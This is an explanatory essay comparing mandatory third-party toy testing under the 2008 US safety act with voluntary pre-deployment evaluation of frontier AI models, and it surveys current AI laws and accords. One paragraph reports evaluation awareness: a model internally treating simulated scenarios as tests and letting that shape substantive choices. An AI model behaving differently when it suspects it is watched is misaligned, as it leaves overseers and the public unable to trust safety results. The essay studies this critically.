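# From voluntary to mandatory toy testing, and what it suggests for evaluating AI before release

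## How toys are tested and how AI models are evaluated before release

In the United States, a company that makes or imports toys for children aged 12 or younger must have an outside laboratory test them before they go on sale. Congress created this requirement in the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 (the 2008 Act), after a wave of toy recalls the year before. The law also required toys to meet ASTM F963, a previously voluntary safety standard written by a private body, ASTM International. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that regulates toys and many other household products, runs the system.

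Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also test their products before release. These tests, called pre-deployment evaluations, check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards hold when people try to get around them. Some laws now affect this testing, but it still depends largely on voluntary agreements and the companies' own policies.

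People interested in AI governance have already studied the CPSC as a possible model for regulating AI, mainly because of its testing and certification rules. Toy testing went from voluntary to mandatory, a change some people now want for AI testing. But toys, unlike AI models, are physical objects with a fairly short list of known hazards, so it matters which parts of the toy system are specific to toys and which would work for any product tested before release.

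### One toy, from factory to shop

The CPSC's *CPC Example* shows firms what a certificate looks like, using a fictional toy. The toy is a shape sorter in blue, red and yellow, made at a factory in Guangzhou, China, in March and April 2023 and imported by Toys Toys Toys Importers of Los Angeles. The importer has the legal duties because the toy was made abroad; if it had been made in the United States, the domestic manufacturer would have them.

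The importer starts by working out which rules apply. ASTM F963 covers toys of all sorts, from rattles to projectile launchers, and the CPSC leaves each firm to identify the sections that fit its product. For the shape sorter, the list includes federal limits on lead, a limit on phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic), a ban on small parts that could choke a child, and the sections of ASTM F963 on sharp edges and points. The list depends on the child's age and the toy's material. For small parts, a federal regulation applies to toys for children under three, while a section of ASTM F963 applies to toys for ages three to six. The CPSC has determined that wood needs no laboratory test for lead, and the importer can cite that determination instead of paying for a test.

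The firm must then choose an accepted laboratory, which is one that an outside body has recognized as competent and that the CPSC has approved for particular tests on children's products. According to the CPSC's *Third Party Testing Guidance*, the agency has accepted more than 600 laboratories worldwide. The CPSC accepts laboratories separately for each rule, so a firm may need two laboratories for one toy.

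The importer then sends samples to a laboratory. The governing statute, printed in *Product certification and labeling* on govinfo, the federal government's publishing site, requires the firm to submit "sufficient samples" of the product, or samples "identical in all material respects" to it, before importing or distributing the toy. The laboratory measures lead and other heavy metals. It checks for hazardous edges and points when the toy arrives and again after use-and-abuse testing, a set of drops, pulls and twists that imitate rough play. Different pigments can contain different amounts of lead, so the blue, red and yellow paints may each need a separate test. In the example, one laboratory in Guangzhou does all of this in May 2023 and reports the results.

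The laboratory's part ends with the report. The importer itself writes the Children's Product Certificate, the document in which it declares that the toy meets the rules. The CPSC prescribes seven elements but no format:

- the product
- every safety rule that the certificate covers
- the firm that certifies
- the person who keeps the test records
- the date and place of manufacture
- the date and place of testing
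- the laboratory

A manufacturer or importer can write the certificate in an ordinary word processor, and some laboratories offer to draft it for a fee. According to the CPSC, the manufacturer or importer remains legally responsible for the certificate no matter who drafts it, and a firm that knowingly issues a materially false one faces enforcement.

The toy can now ship with its certificate, on paper or as an electronic link, and the importer must give distributors and retailers access to it. Until this year, the CPSC saw a certificate only when it asked for one. The revised rule requires importers to file certificate data electronically with customs, starting July 8, 2026 for most imports, according to the CPSC's *Certificates of Compliance and eFiling*. The firm must also keep its test records for at least five years and test the toy again periodically and whenever it makes a change that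 could affect compliance.

No CPSC official has to inspect or approve the shape sorter at any point in this sequence. The importer may print "Meets CPSC Safety Requirements" on the box if it has properly certified the toy, but the CPSC forbids wording such as "CPSC-approved" because the agency has not approved the toy. Congress set up the CPSC in 1972 to protect the public against unreasonable risks of injury, and the agency does so primarily after products have entered commerce, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* explains. The agency once had the power to make manufacturers notify it of new products before distributing them. Congress repealed that power in 1981, according to a note in govinfo, and the 2008 Act gave the job of testing toys before sale to private laboratories rather than government inspectors.

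Under the statute, a toy that has been tested and certified must still meet the rules. If a later batch of shape sorters contains too much lead, those toys are illegal despite the certificate, and an importer that learns of the problem must tell the CPSC immediately.

### One AI model, from training to release

In AI, for example, the developer Anthropic published a report on a new model, called a system card, on September 1, 2026. *System Card* (2026) runs to more than 200 pages and covers a model that Anthropic offers in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, for organizations that Anthropic has vetted.

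Anthropic trained the model on a mix of public internet text, other datasets and material generated by other models, then trained it further to act as an assistant. It saved snapshots, which are copies of the model at different stages of training, and also kept a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Evaluators need more than one version because they test both what the model is able to do and what an ordinary user could get it to do. Unless otherwise noted, the results in the system card come from the final snapshots.

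Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, in seven areas including catastrophic risks, hacking and the model's honesty. For biological and chemical weapons, it used two thresholds from its own policy. A model crosses the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had passed the lower threshold but not the higher one, and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous Fable model.

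In a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (models now score too high for it to distinguish between them) and because the targets were simulated people. Those reasons are reasonable, but the same company wrote the threshold, ran the test and decided that the result was inconclusive. A toy importer can't set aside a failed lead test in this way, because it needs a passing result to certify the toy.

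Outside testers also evaluated Mythos 5.1. One of them, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, examined whether the model could speed up AI research. METR had 10 business days of access through an API, the interface by which outside software sends requests to a model, and could see the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). It relied mainly on information Anthropic supplied, which consisted of scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member, and supplemented this with its own tests. METR worked under an unpaid agreement. It drafted its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

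Anthropic considers outside testers' findings but makes the launch decision itself. It also announces the release, as it did for the next version on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The observations that METR (2026) published on release day dated from September 23, nearly seven weeks earlier, and METR's later work calls the snapshot it examined "Model 3 Early". Toy law requires the tested sample to match the product, but how closely METR's snapshot matched the released model depends on how much the model changed in those weeks.

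OpenAI follows a broadly similar process under its own rules. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it assessed the model's hacking ability against the "Critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework and promised a system card at launch. Its staff and outsiders also tried to "jailbreak" the model, or persuade it to bypass its safeguards. OpenAI also lists an alignment evaluation, which checks whether the model behaves as its developers intend and can block the company from using it internally. Toy testing has no equivalent step. Toys have to be tested before sale because that is when children start using them, whereas an AI model can do damage while it is still inside the company that built it.

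### Standards, tests, certificates, accreditation and audits

A standard is a written set of requirements, for example, that a toy for children under eight must have no hazardous edges. A test is a procedure for checking whether a sample meets a requirement. A certificate is a statement by a responsible party that the product meets the requirement. Accreditation is formal recognition by an outside body that a laboratory is competent and impartial.

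An audit covers more than a test. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims to establish whether its information is accurate or whether it meets applicable standards. In US toy law, the word mainly refers to the periodic audits that testing laboratories must undergo to keep their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues want audits of AI developers themselves, covering their security, their internal use of models and how they make safety decisions.

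Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterizes a system, while verification confirms that a specific claim is true. A toy laboratory does both when it measures the lead in paint and compares it with a legal limit. AI evaluators often only measure. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, it gathered evidence about the model's ability to do AI research, but stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR's summary is therefore informative, but it is not comparable to a pass from a toy laboratory.

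A capability test may also fail to produce a firm number. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. It could not find one, and concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks to establish a limit by testing alone. METR still judged, based on several kinds of evidence, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Toy laboratories don't need to combine evidence in this way to identify a choking hazard, because they can check whether a loose part fits inside a test cylinder.

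Tests also differ in who does them. In first-party testing, the maker tests its own product, while in third-party testing someone else does. The toy statute defines a third-party laboratory as one that the product's maker does not own, manage or control, with an exception for certain company laboratories that have safeguards against the owner's influence. Federal law lets makers of many products for adults certify them based on their own "reasonable testing program", but Congress required third-party testing for children's products.

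By this measure, most pre-deployment evaluation is first-party testing with some third-party work added. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products do. Several of them work for organizations that carry out such assessments, including METR, so they have an interest in more outside scrutiny, but the contrast between the shape sorter and Mythos 5.1 supports their claim. They also point out that a developer's own staff can see nearly everything about a model but have a conflict of interest, while outsiders may have no conflict but too little access to judge the risk. Toy laboratories hardly face this problem, because they can cut a toy open to find out what is in it.

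Unlike toys, recent AI models can often tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states go through transcripts of simulated situations, and a judge then scored each one. In 43% of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect in either direction, so outside readers cannot correct the safety results for it.

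## How the 2007 toy recalls led to mandatory testing

Before 2008, US toy makers had one broad voluntary standard and a handful of federal bans, and no law required them to have an outside laboratory check toys against either. Congress changed this after companies recalled millions of toys in 2006 and 2007. Lead paint on Chinese-made toys did largely show the need for testing, as the usual account holds, but many of the recalled toys had a different problem that testing alone would not have fixed.

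### Toy safety before the recalls

The law limited when the CPSC could write mandatory safety standards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008*, the agency had to rely on a voluntary standard whenever following it would adequately reduce the risk and most firms were likely to comply. From 1990 through 2006, the CPSC helped complete 352 voluntary standards and issued 36 mandatory ones. Those figures come from toy industry testimony at two 2007 Senate hearings, published in the Appropriations Committee's *Enhancing the Safety of Our Toys* (2008).

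The voluntary standard for toys was ASTM F963. According to ASTM International's *Safer Children's Toys*, the committee responsible for it includes experts from academia, consumer groups, industry and government. A few hazards also had mandatory rules. Since 1978, for example, federal law had banned toys whose paint contained more than 0.06% lead by weight.

At the September hearing, Nancy Nord, the CPSC's acting chairman, explained why importers did not have to certify that their toys met the lead paint ban. Of the five statutes the agency enforced, only the Consumer Product Safety Act provided for certificates of compliance. The ban came under that act, but past commissioners had interpreted the certification clause as applying to "standards" and not to "bans". Nord had asked the agency's lawyers to look for another legal basis, and she did not know why nobody had acted earlier.

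The CPSC also had little capacity to check toys itself. Its laboratory occupied a 1950s missile site in Maryland, where some of the buildings did not meet code. One employee did the drop tests and small-parts tests on toys, while colleagues handled lead and electrical testing. The agency had no staff in China and did no testing at US ports. Nord said the country imported $614 billion of products under the CPSC's jurisdiction in 2006, including $246 billion from China. The agency's budget request for 2008 was about $63 million, or roughly one cent for every $100 of those imports. Thomas Moore, the other commissioner, told the senators that the agency had lost some of its key staff through years of buyouts and early retirements.

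### Lead paint

In June 2007, the toy company RC2 recalled about 1.5 million Thomas & Friends wooden trains and other railway toys because their paint contained lead, according to the CPSC's *RC2 Corp. Recalls Various Thomas & Friends Wooden Railway Toys* (2007). Mattel and its subsidiary Fisher-Price then announced several lead paint recalls. The figures below are the numbers of toys they imported, from the Federal Register's *Mattel, Inc. and Fisher-Price, Inc., Provisional Acceptance of a Settlement Agreement* (2009).

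| Recall announced | Toys with lead paint | Units imported (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2007 | Fisher-Price: Sesame Street, Dora the Explorer and other character toys | 967,000 |
| August 14, 2007 | Mattel: "Sarge" toy cars | 253,000 |
| September 4, 2007 | Mattel: Barbie furniture and pet playsets | 633,000 |
| September 4, 2007 | Fisher-Price: GEOTRAX locomotives and Bongo Band toys | 91,900 |
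| October 25, 2007 | Fisher-Price: Go Diego Go rescue boats | 37,500 |

The 1978 ban covered every toy in this table, and tests in 2007 found samples of each above the legal limit. A new standard would have made no difference, because the toys were already illegal. There was no reliable check that toys on sale met the existing rule, and stores sold the GEOTRAX locomotives for almost a year before the recall. The companies reported no injuries when they recalled the toys, but a child with lead poisoning may show no obvious injury that a parent could trace to a toy.

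Some companies tested toys before 2008. Carter Keithley, president of the Toy Industry Association, told the June hearing that makers tested toys before shipping them from overseas and sampled them again when they arrived, and that major retailers repeated the process. He said the toys under discussion, including the Thomas trains, had gone through this testing. When Durbin asked how trains with lead paint had then reached American stores, Keithley said he could not explain it.

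Senator Amy Klobuchar said at a September hearing that the problem was how often companies tested, not necessarily how well. A factory may submit a good sample and later switch to another supplier's paint, and a single test before launch would miss the change. Toys "R" Us told the same hearing that it would start requiring its suppliers to certify testing for every batch, and that it was paying an independent laboratory to retest toys taken from its shelves. Claims Journal (2008) reported from that winter's Toy Fair that Nord thought the lead paint recalls showed a breakdown in quality control.

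Penalties had not been much of a deterrent either. In June 2009, Mattel agreed to pay $2.3 million for itself and Fisher-Price. The CPSC's *Mattel, Fisher-Price to Pay $2.3 Million Civil Penalty* (2009) describes this as the highest penalty to date for importing or distributing products that violated a CPSC rule. It was about $1.16 per imported toy, and the toys sold for between $3 and $40. The recalls probably cost the companies more than the penalty did. Both companies denied knowingly breaking the law. RC2 agreed to pay $1.25 million later that year, according to the CPSC's *RC2 Corp. to Pay $1.25 Million Civil Penalty* (2009).

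### Magnets

The magnet recalls had a different cause. Magnetix, a building toy from Rose Art Industries, contained small, powerful magnets that fell out when their plastic casings broke. If a child swallows more than one, the magnets can attract each other and block or perforate the intestine. Kenneth Sweet, 20 months old, died this way on Thanksgiving Day 2005 after swallowing magnets that had fallen into a carpet.

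Durbin said the CPSC had learned of the danger that May, when a five-year-old needed intestinal surgery. The first recall came in March 2006, and a full recall followed in May 2007. Nancy Cowles of Kids In Danger, a child safety group, told the June hearing that the first recall did not require stores to take the toy off their shelves. The CPSC had to negotiate the wording of recall notices with the company, which Durbin described as uncooperative.

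Mattel's magnetic toys were a much larger case. The company recalled 2.4 million Polly Pocket play sets in November 2006, according to the CPSC's *Serious Injuries Prompt Recall of Mattel's Polly Pocket Magnetic Play Sets* (2006). After receiving more than 400 further reports of loose magnets (CPSC, 2007), it expanded the recall to about 7.3 million sets on August 14, 2007. The Washington Times' *Recall at a Glance* (2007) lists three more magnetic toys that Mattel recalled that day: Batman and One Piece figures (345,000 sets), Barbie and Tanner (683,000) and Doggie Day Care (1 million). Only the "Sarge" cars were recalled that day for lead paint, and the magnetic toys made up about 97% of the units in what became the year's best-known recall. Since 2003, at least one US child had died and 19 others had needed surgery because of magnets in toys, according to government figures in an Associated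 Press report in The Washington Times (2007).

No federal rule addressed magnets in toys. The ban on small parts applied to toys for children under three, and Keithley said companies sold the magnetic toys for older children. He said he did not believe anyone had envisioned children swallowing the magnets. By his account, the ASTM committee began work on the problem in about February 2006 and finished about 14 months later. JD Supra's *Take Heed of Important Revisions* describes the revised standard, F963-07, which came out in the spring of 2007.

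Until then, F963 had no requirement for this hazard, so a laboratory could have tested a magnetic toy against every section and passed it. Poor manufacturing also contributed, according to Durbin, who said that the Magnetix casings had not been made properly. But testers need a reason to check whether a magnet comes loose and a rule for deciding whether that counts as a failure. The CPSC later credited the magnet requirements in F963 with reducing recalls, which fits the view that the standard had been the weak point.

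The magnet cases show a risk in copying the 2008 Act for AI. Lead paint had been on the toy list for three decades, but magnets were added only after a child had died. Similarly, a law that required outside laboratories to run a fixed list of tests on AI models would help with known dangers, such as assistance with biological weapons, but would do little about dangers not yet on the list.

### Lead jewelry

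In 2006 a four-year-old boy from Minneapolis died after swallowing a heart-shaped metal charm from a bracelet that Reebok had given away with children's shoes. A CDC report attributed his death to acute lead poisoning. Reebok recalled about 300,000 bracelets that March, according to the CPSC's *Reebok Recalls Bracelet Linked to Child's Lead Poisoning Death* (2006).

The 1978 ban did not apply here because it covered paint and other surface coatings, not solid metal. Another statute banned toxic levels of accessible lead in children's products, but no regulation set a limit for jewelry. The CPSC had only an enforcement policy, under which it urged manufacturers to keep lead below 0.06% by weight, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Reebok to Pay Record $1 Million Civil Penalty for Lead Violation* (2008). The agency proposed a rule in January 2007, but Nord told the September hearing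 that it was still not in place.

The CPSC could act against dangerous jewelry once it found it. Between February 2005 and October 2007, the agency announced 37 recalls covering 17.7 million pieces of children's metal jewelry. But manufacturers had no binding numerical limit to test against and no duty to test.

### Who wanted a mandate

In June 2007 the toy industry opposed new powers for the CPSC. Keithley said in written testimony that the agency already had enough authority but needed more money to use it. He also argued that no government system of standards or testing could cope with the thousands of new toys companies produced each year.

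By September, after the summer's recalls, the industry had changed its position. On September 6 the Toy Industry Association announced a three-point program that began with support for a federal requirement for safety testing and inspection. The association was also working with the American National Standards Institute, a private body that coordinates voluntary standards, on criteria for qualifying laboratories, according to *U.S. Toy Industry Backs Federal Testing Requirements*.

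Companies had several reasons to want a mandate. One was to avoid different rules in different states. Jerry Storch, the chief executive of Toys "R" Us, asked for a strong and well-funded CPSC "rather than a patchwork quilt of potentially contradictory state legislation". He also said that customers were asking how they could be sure toys were safe. Keithley testified that nearly half of new toy sales came in the last quarter of the year, so the industry had to answer that question before the holidays. Even a company that tested its own toys could lose sales if a competitor's recall frightened parents away from toys in general.

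A mandate would also impose the same costs on competitors that did little testing. No executive at the hearings gave this as a reason, but it would have made sense for a large company. CPSC commissioner Robert Adler later wrote in *Supplemental Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler* (2011) that most manufacturers already met or exceeded the new requirements, and that concerns about cost were better justified for small businesses.

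Others had different priorities. Nord wanted the power to require certificates under all the agency's statutes, a ban on selling recalled products, and a modern laboratory. Moore asked for budget increases of 10% to 15% a year. Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, wanted Congress to restore the CPSC's staff to its 1974 level of more than 700. Mattel's chief executive, Robert Eckert, proposed holding Chinese subcontractors accountable, as Yen reported in *No quick fix for China product recalls* (2007). Cowles argued that the CPSC should not have to depend on a company's cooperation to warn the public.

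The bill that became the 2008 Act included third-party testing from the start. Occupational Health & Safety's *ANSI Outlines 'Toolbox' of Toy Safety Initiatives* (2007) reported in November that H.R. 4040, then a week old, would make such testing mandatory for toys. The House passed its first version 407–0 in December, and the Senate passed its own 79–13 in March 2008. After months of negotiation, the House approved the final bill 424–1 on July 30 and the Senate approved it 89–3 the next day. President George W. Bush signed it on August 14, exactly one year after Mattel's largest recall. In *Federal Law a Tribute to Participatory Government* (2008), Keithley welcomed the law, though he had resisted its main idea 14 months earlier.

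The Act did not require the government to approve new toys before sale, although Adler cites a 1982 survey in which 88% of Americans wanted this. It also did not give firms the single national set of rules that Storch had wanted, because it let states keep some existing toy safety requirements and apply for permission to set stricter ones.

### What the Act required

Sections 101, 102 and 106 of the U.S. *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008* form the core of the new system, and each addresses a different part of the problem.

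Section 101 cut the limit for lead in paint from 0.06% to 0.009% and created a limit for lead anywhere else in a children's product, so jewelry now had a binding limit. The new limit started at 600 parts per million and fell in two steps to 100. The section exempts parts that a child cannot reach, but it does not count paint or electroplating as a barrier.

The limits depend on how much lead a part contains, not on how much a child is likely to absorb. Leone and Berger criticized this as unscientific in *The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, Its Implementation And Its Liability Implications*. Both are lawyers who defend manufacturers, but one of their examples strongly supports the criticism. Makers of children's all-terrain vehicles submitted an analysis showing that a child would take in far less lead from parts such as brass tire valves than the accepted levels in food and water.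 The CPSC still refused an exclusion, because the Act allowed one only where a child would absorb no lead. It then suspended enforcement for those vehicles until 2011.

Section 102 required children's products to be tested and certified before sale. It also required the CPSC to write rules for periodic retesting, for testing after a material change (such as a new source of parts) and for protecting laboratories from pressure by manufacturers. These rules matter for a case like the lead-painted trains if, as Klobuchar suspected, occasional testing had missed bad batches.

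Section 106 turned the industry's standard, F963-07, into federal law, including its new requirements for magnets. It excluded a few parts of the standard, such as provisions that repeated existing federal rules. Congress also told the CPSC to assess within a year how well F963 dealt with magnets, toxic substances, cords, battery-operated toys and some other hazards, and to write stricter rules where these would further reduce injuries.

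### A slow start

The testing duties took effect in stages. For each safety rule, the CPSC first had to publish the requirements for accrediting laboratories, and third-party testing then became mandatory for products made more than 90 days later. The lead paint rule came first, followed by rules for products such as cribs and pacifiers, small parts, and metal jewelry. The 90 days gave laboratories time to qualify before companies needed them, and the CPSC could extend a deadline by up to 60 days if too few had qualified.

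| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 12, 2008 | Manufacturers must certify products that fall under CPSC rules, including products for adults |
| December 2008 | Third-party testing for lead paint begins |
| February 2009 | Third-party testing for small parts begins |
| February 10, 2009 | F963 becomes mandatory; the 600 ppm lead limit and the phthalate limits take effect; the CPSC suspends enforcement of many testing and certification duties |
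| March 2009 | Third-party testing for lead in children's metal jewelry begins |
| August 14, 2009 | The general lead limit falls to 300 ppm and the paint limit to 0.009% |
| August 14, 2011 | The general lead limit falls to 100 ppm |
| October 19, 2011 | The CPSC approves its rule on continued testing |
| December 31, 2011 | The suspension ends for third-party testing against F963 |
| February 8, 2013 | The rule on continued testing takes effect |

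The suspension of enforcement, known as a stay, was supposed to last one year, but the CPSC extended it for many products. It did not apply to third-party testing for lead paint, small parts or metal jewelry, so the duties most closely connected to the lead recalls remained in force. Companies also still had to meet the underlying safety limits. For almost three years, toys legally had to comply with F963, but the CPSC did not enforce the requirement for outside laboratory testing to that standard.

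A separate dispute concerned toys made before the new limits took effect. The CPSC decided that the lead limits applied to anything sold after February 10, 2009, regardless of when it was made, and rejected an industry petition to exempt existing inventory. The agency's lawyers at first concluded that the phthalate limits did not apply to existing inventory, because those limits came under a different statute. A federal court disagreed, and the CPSC reversed its position on February 6, which left companies that had relied on the earlier opinion four days to pull the affected toys.

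The delays were partly due to the amount of work Congress had assigned to a small agency. Leone and Berger counted 42 deadlines over five years and noted that Congress had been slow to appropriate the money. The rule on continued testing was due within 15 months of the Act and took 38. Adler said the delay was largely because companies had asked for more flexibility, which the CPSC gave them. Two of his fellow commissioners, including Nord, wanted to propose the rule again because Congress had amended the Act that August, but the majority refused.

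Timing would be a harder problem for a regulator of AI. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after it published the system card for Fable 5.1, so a testing rule that took 38 months to write could be out of date before it applied to anyone. A toy rule can survive such a delay because lead remains just as poisonous. Even so, the full system of toy testing was not in place until February 2013, more than five years after the Thomas recall, when the requirements for periodic testing and for retesting after a material change took effect.

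## Which AI evaluations are voluntary and which are required

US toy law requires companies to pay an outside laboratory to test their toys against a binding standard, but not to get government approval before selling them. Most AI rules require less. By December 2026, California required large developers to publish safety policies, and the European Union required them to evaluate their most capable models. Outside testing was still almost entirely voluntary, and neither the United States nor the EU required developers to get approval before release.

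| Arrangement | Publish a safety policy | Run tests | Let outsiders test | Get approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own safety policies | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | No |
| Agreements with US and UK government testers | No | No | Voluntary | No |
| White House accord (September 2026) | No | No | Voluntary audit of internal controls | No |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | No | No | Voluntary, "where appropriate" | No |
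| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Required | Company chooses its tests and publishes a summary | Optional, but company must disclose it | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | Required | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | No |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Policy goes to the regulator, under the code | Required | Expected under the code, with exceptions | No |

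### Safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote a safety policy before any law required one. These policies describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company would then put in place. Each company sets its own thresholds for these abilities, judges whether its models have crossed them and can rewrite its policy.

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, made part of this mandatory. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers certain topics, such as how it assesses catastrophic risks and whether it uses outside evaluators. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the company still decides what counts as too dangerous, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must summarize its risk assessments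 and state how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require it to use any.

Under a comparable toy law, each manufacturer would choose its own lead limit, publish it and pay a fine for exceeding it. Parents could compare the limits, but a manufacturer that chose a very high one would not break the law.

New York's RAISE Act has similar core requirements. When both laws were still bills, Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that they and a Michigan bill would all require major developers to publish their safety and security protocols. New York's law, enacted in December 2025, will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around publishing safety frameworks.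 Publication is the easiest requirement for companies to accept, since the largest ones were already publishing their frameworks.

### Required tests in the European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The requirement has applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could begin issuing fines in August 2026.

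The Act does not list particular tests; the details are in the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can choose to sign. Signatories agree to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They also agree to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Meta declined to sign when the code came out. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act, but it can try to show compliance in another way. The EU therefore requires evaluation, but it is not clear that it requires outside evaluation.

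Few other places have gone even this far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions where no frontier developer is based. None of the 19 others legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Only 22% of the provisions the study found were in binding law, and almost none of the public bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on the results.

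### Voluntary access for outsiders

The US government tests models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024 with the Commerce Department body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to share early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

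President Donald Trump expanded these arrangements in an executive order on June 2, 2026. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. In May, Trump had rejected a draft that required a 90-day review, according to The Next Web.

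The White House finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. Outsiders cannot judge whether a test is demanding without knowing what it measures, though there may be good security reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret. By contrast, anyone can obtain the standard that toys must meet.

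The testers' independence is also in question. In November, the Associated Press reported that officials at a Commerce Department center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) calls the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name for CAISI.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also relies on companies' cooperation, though it can get extensive access. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) describes its tests of two OpenAI models with their safeguards turned off. The institute can publish an alarming result, but it has no power to keep a model off the market.

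On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on AI development at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the companies would set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to assess them and form a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign.

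The accord had no dates at first. In December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. But the accord is still voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors will also check each company's own controls, so a good audit would not necessarily mean that a model had passed a safety test.

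Six countries and ten companies signed a looser agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on November 9. Its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

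### Approval before release

The June order explicitly does not create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Built In, *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). The EU does not require approval either, but the AI Act lets the Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market, which is close to how the CPSC works. Since 2023, China has required many public generative AI services to undergo a security assessment and register with regulators, but that process largely concerns what content the services may generate.

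In the United States, the developer formally decides whether to release a model. The day before the White House accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard. Another company with the same evidence could have gone ahead without anyone's permission.

Three proposals in Congress would change this. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who does the testing and in what has to happen before release:

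- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, relies on independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess models. It sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, also relies on independent organizations, but it would license advanced models. A developer could not release one without approval.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models against government standards before the company used them internally or released them, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

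The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Maloy.

None of these proposals closely copies the toy system, which combines private laboratories with binding standards and no government approval. FRONTIER uses private testers but has no binding standards, while SAFE has binding standards but makes the government do the testing. Government testing may suit AI better than toys, because there are only about five frontier developers, while so many companies make toys that the CPSC needs hundreds of laboratories. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued of an earlier proposal that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent at that scale.

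Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's existing approach, so it may change current practice less than it appears to. If they are right, companies may already find the voluntary review hard to refuse, although no statute requires it.

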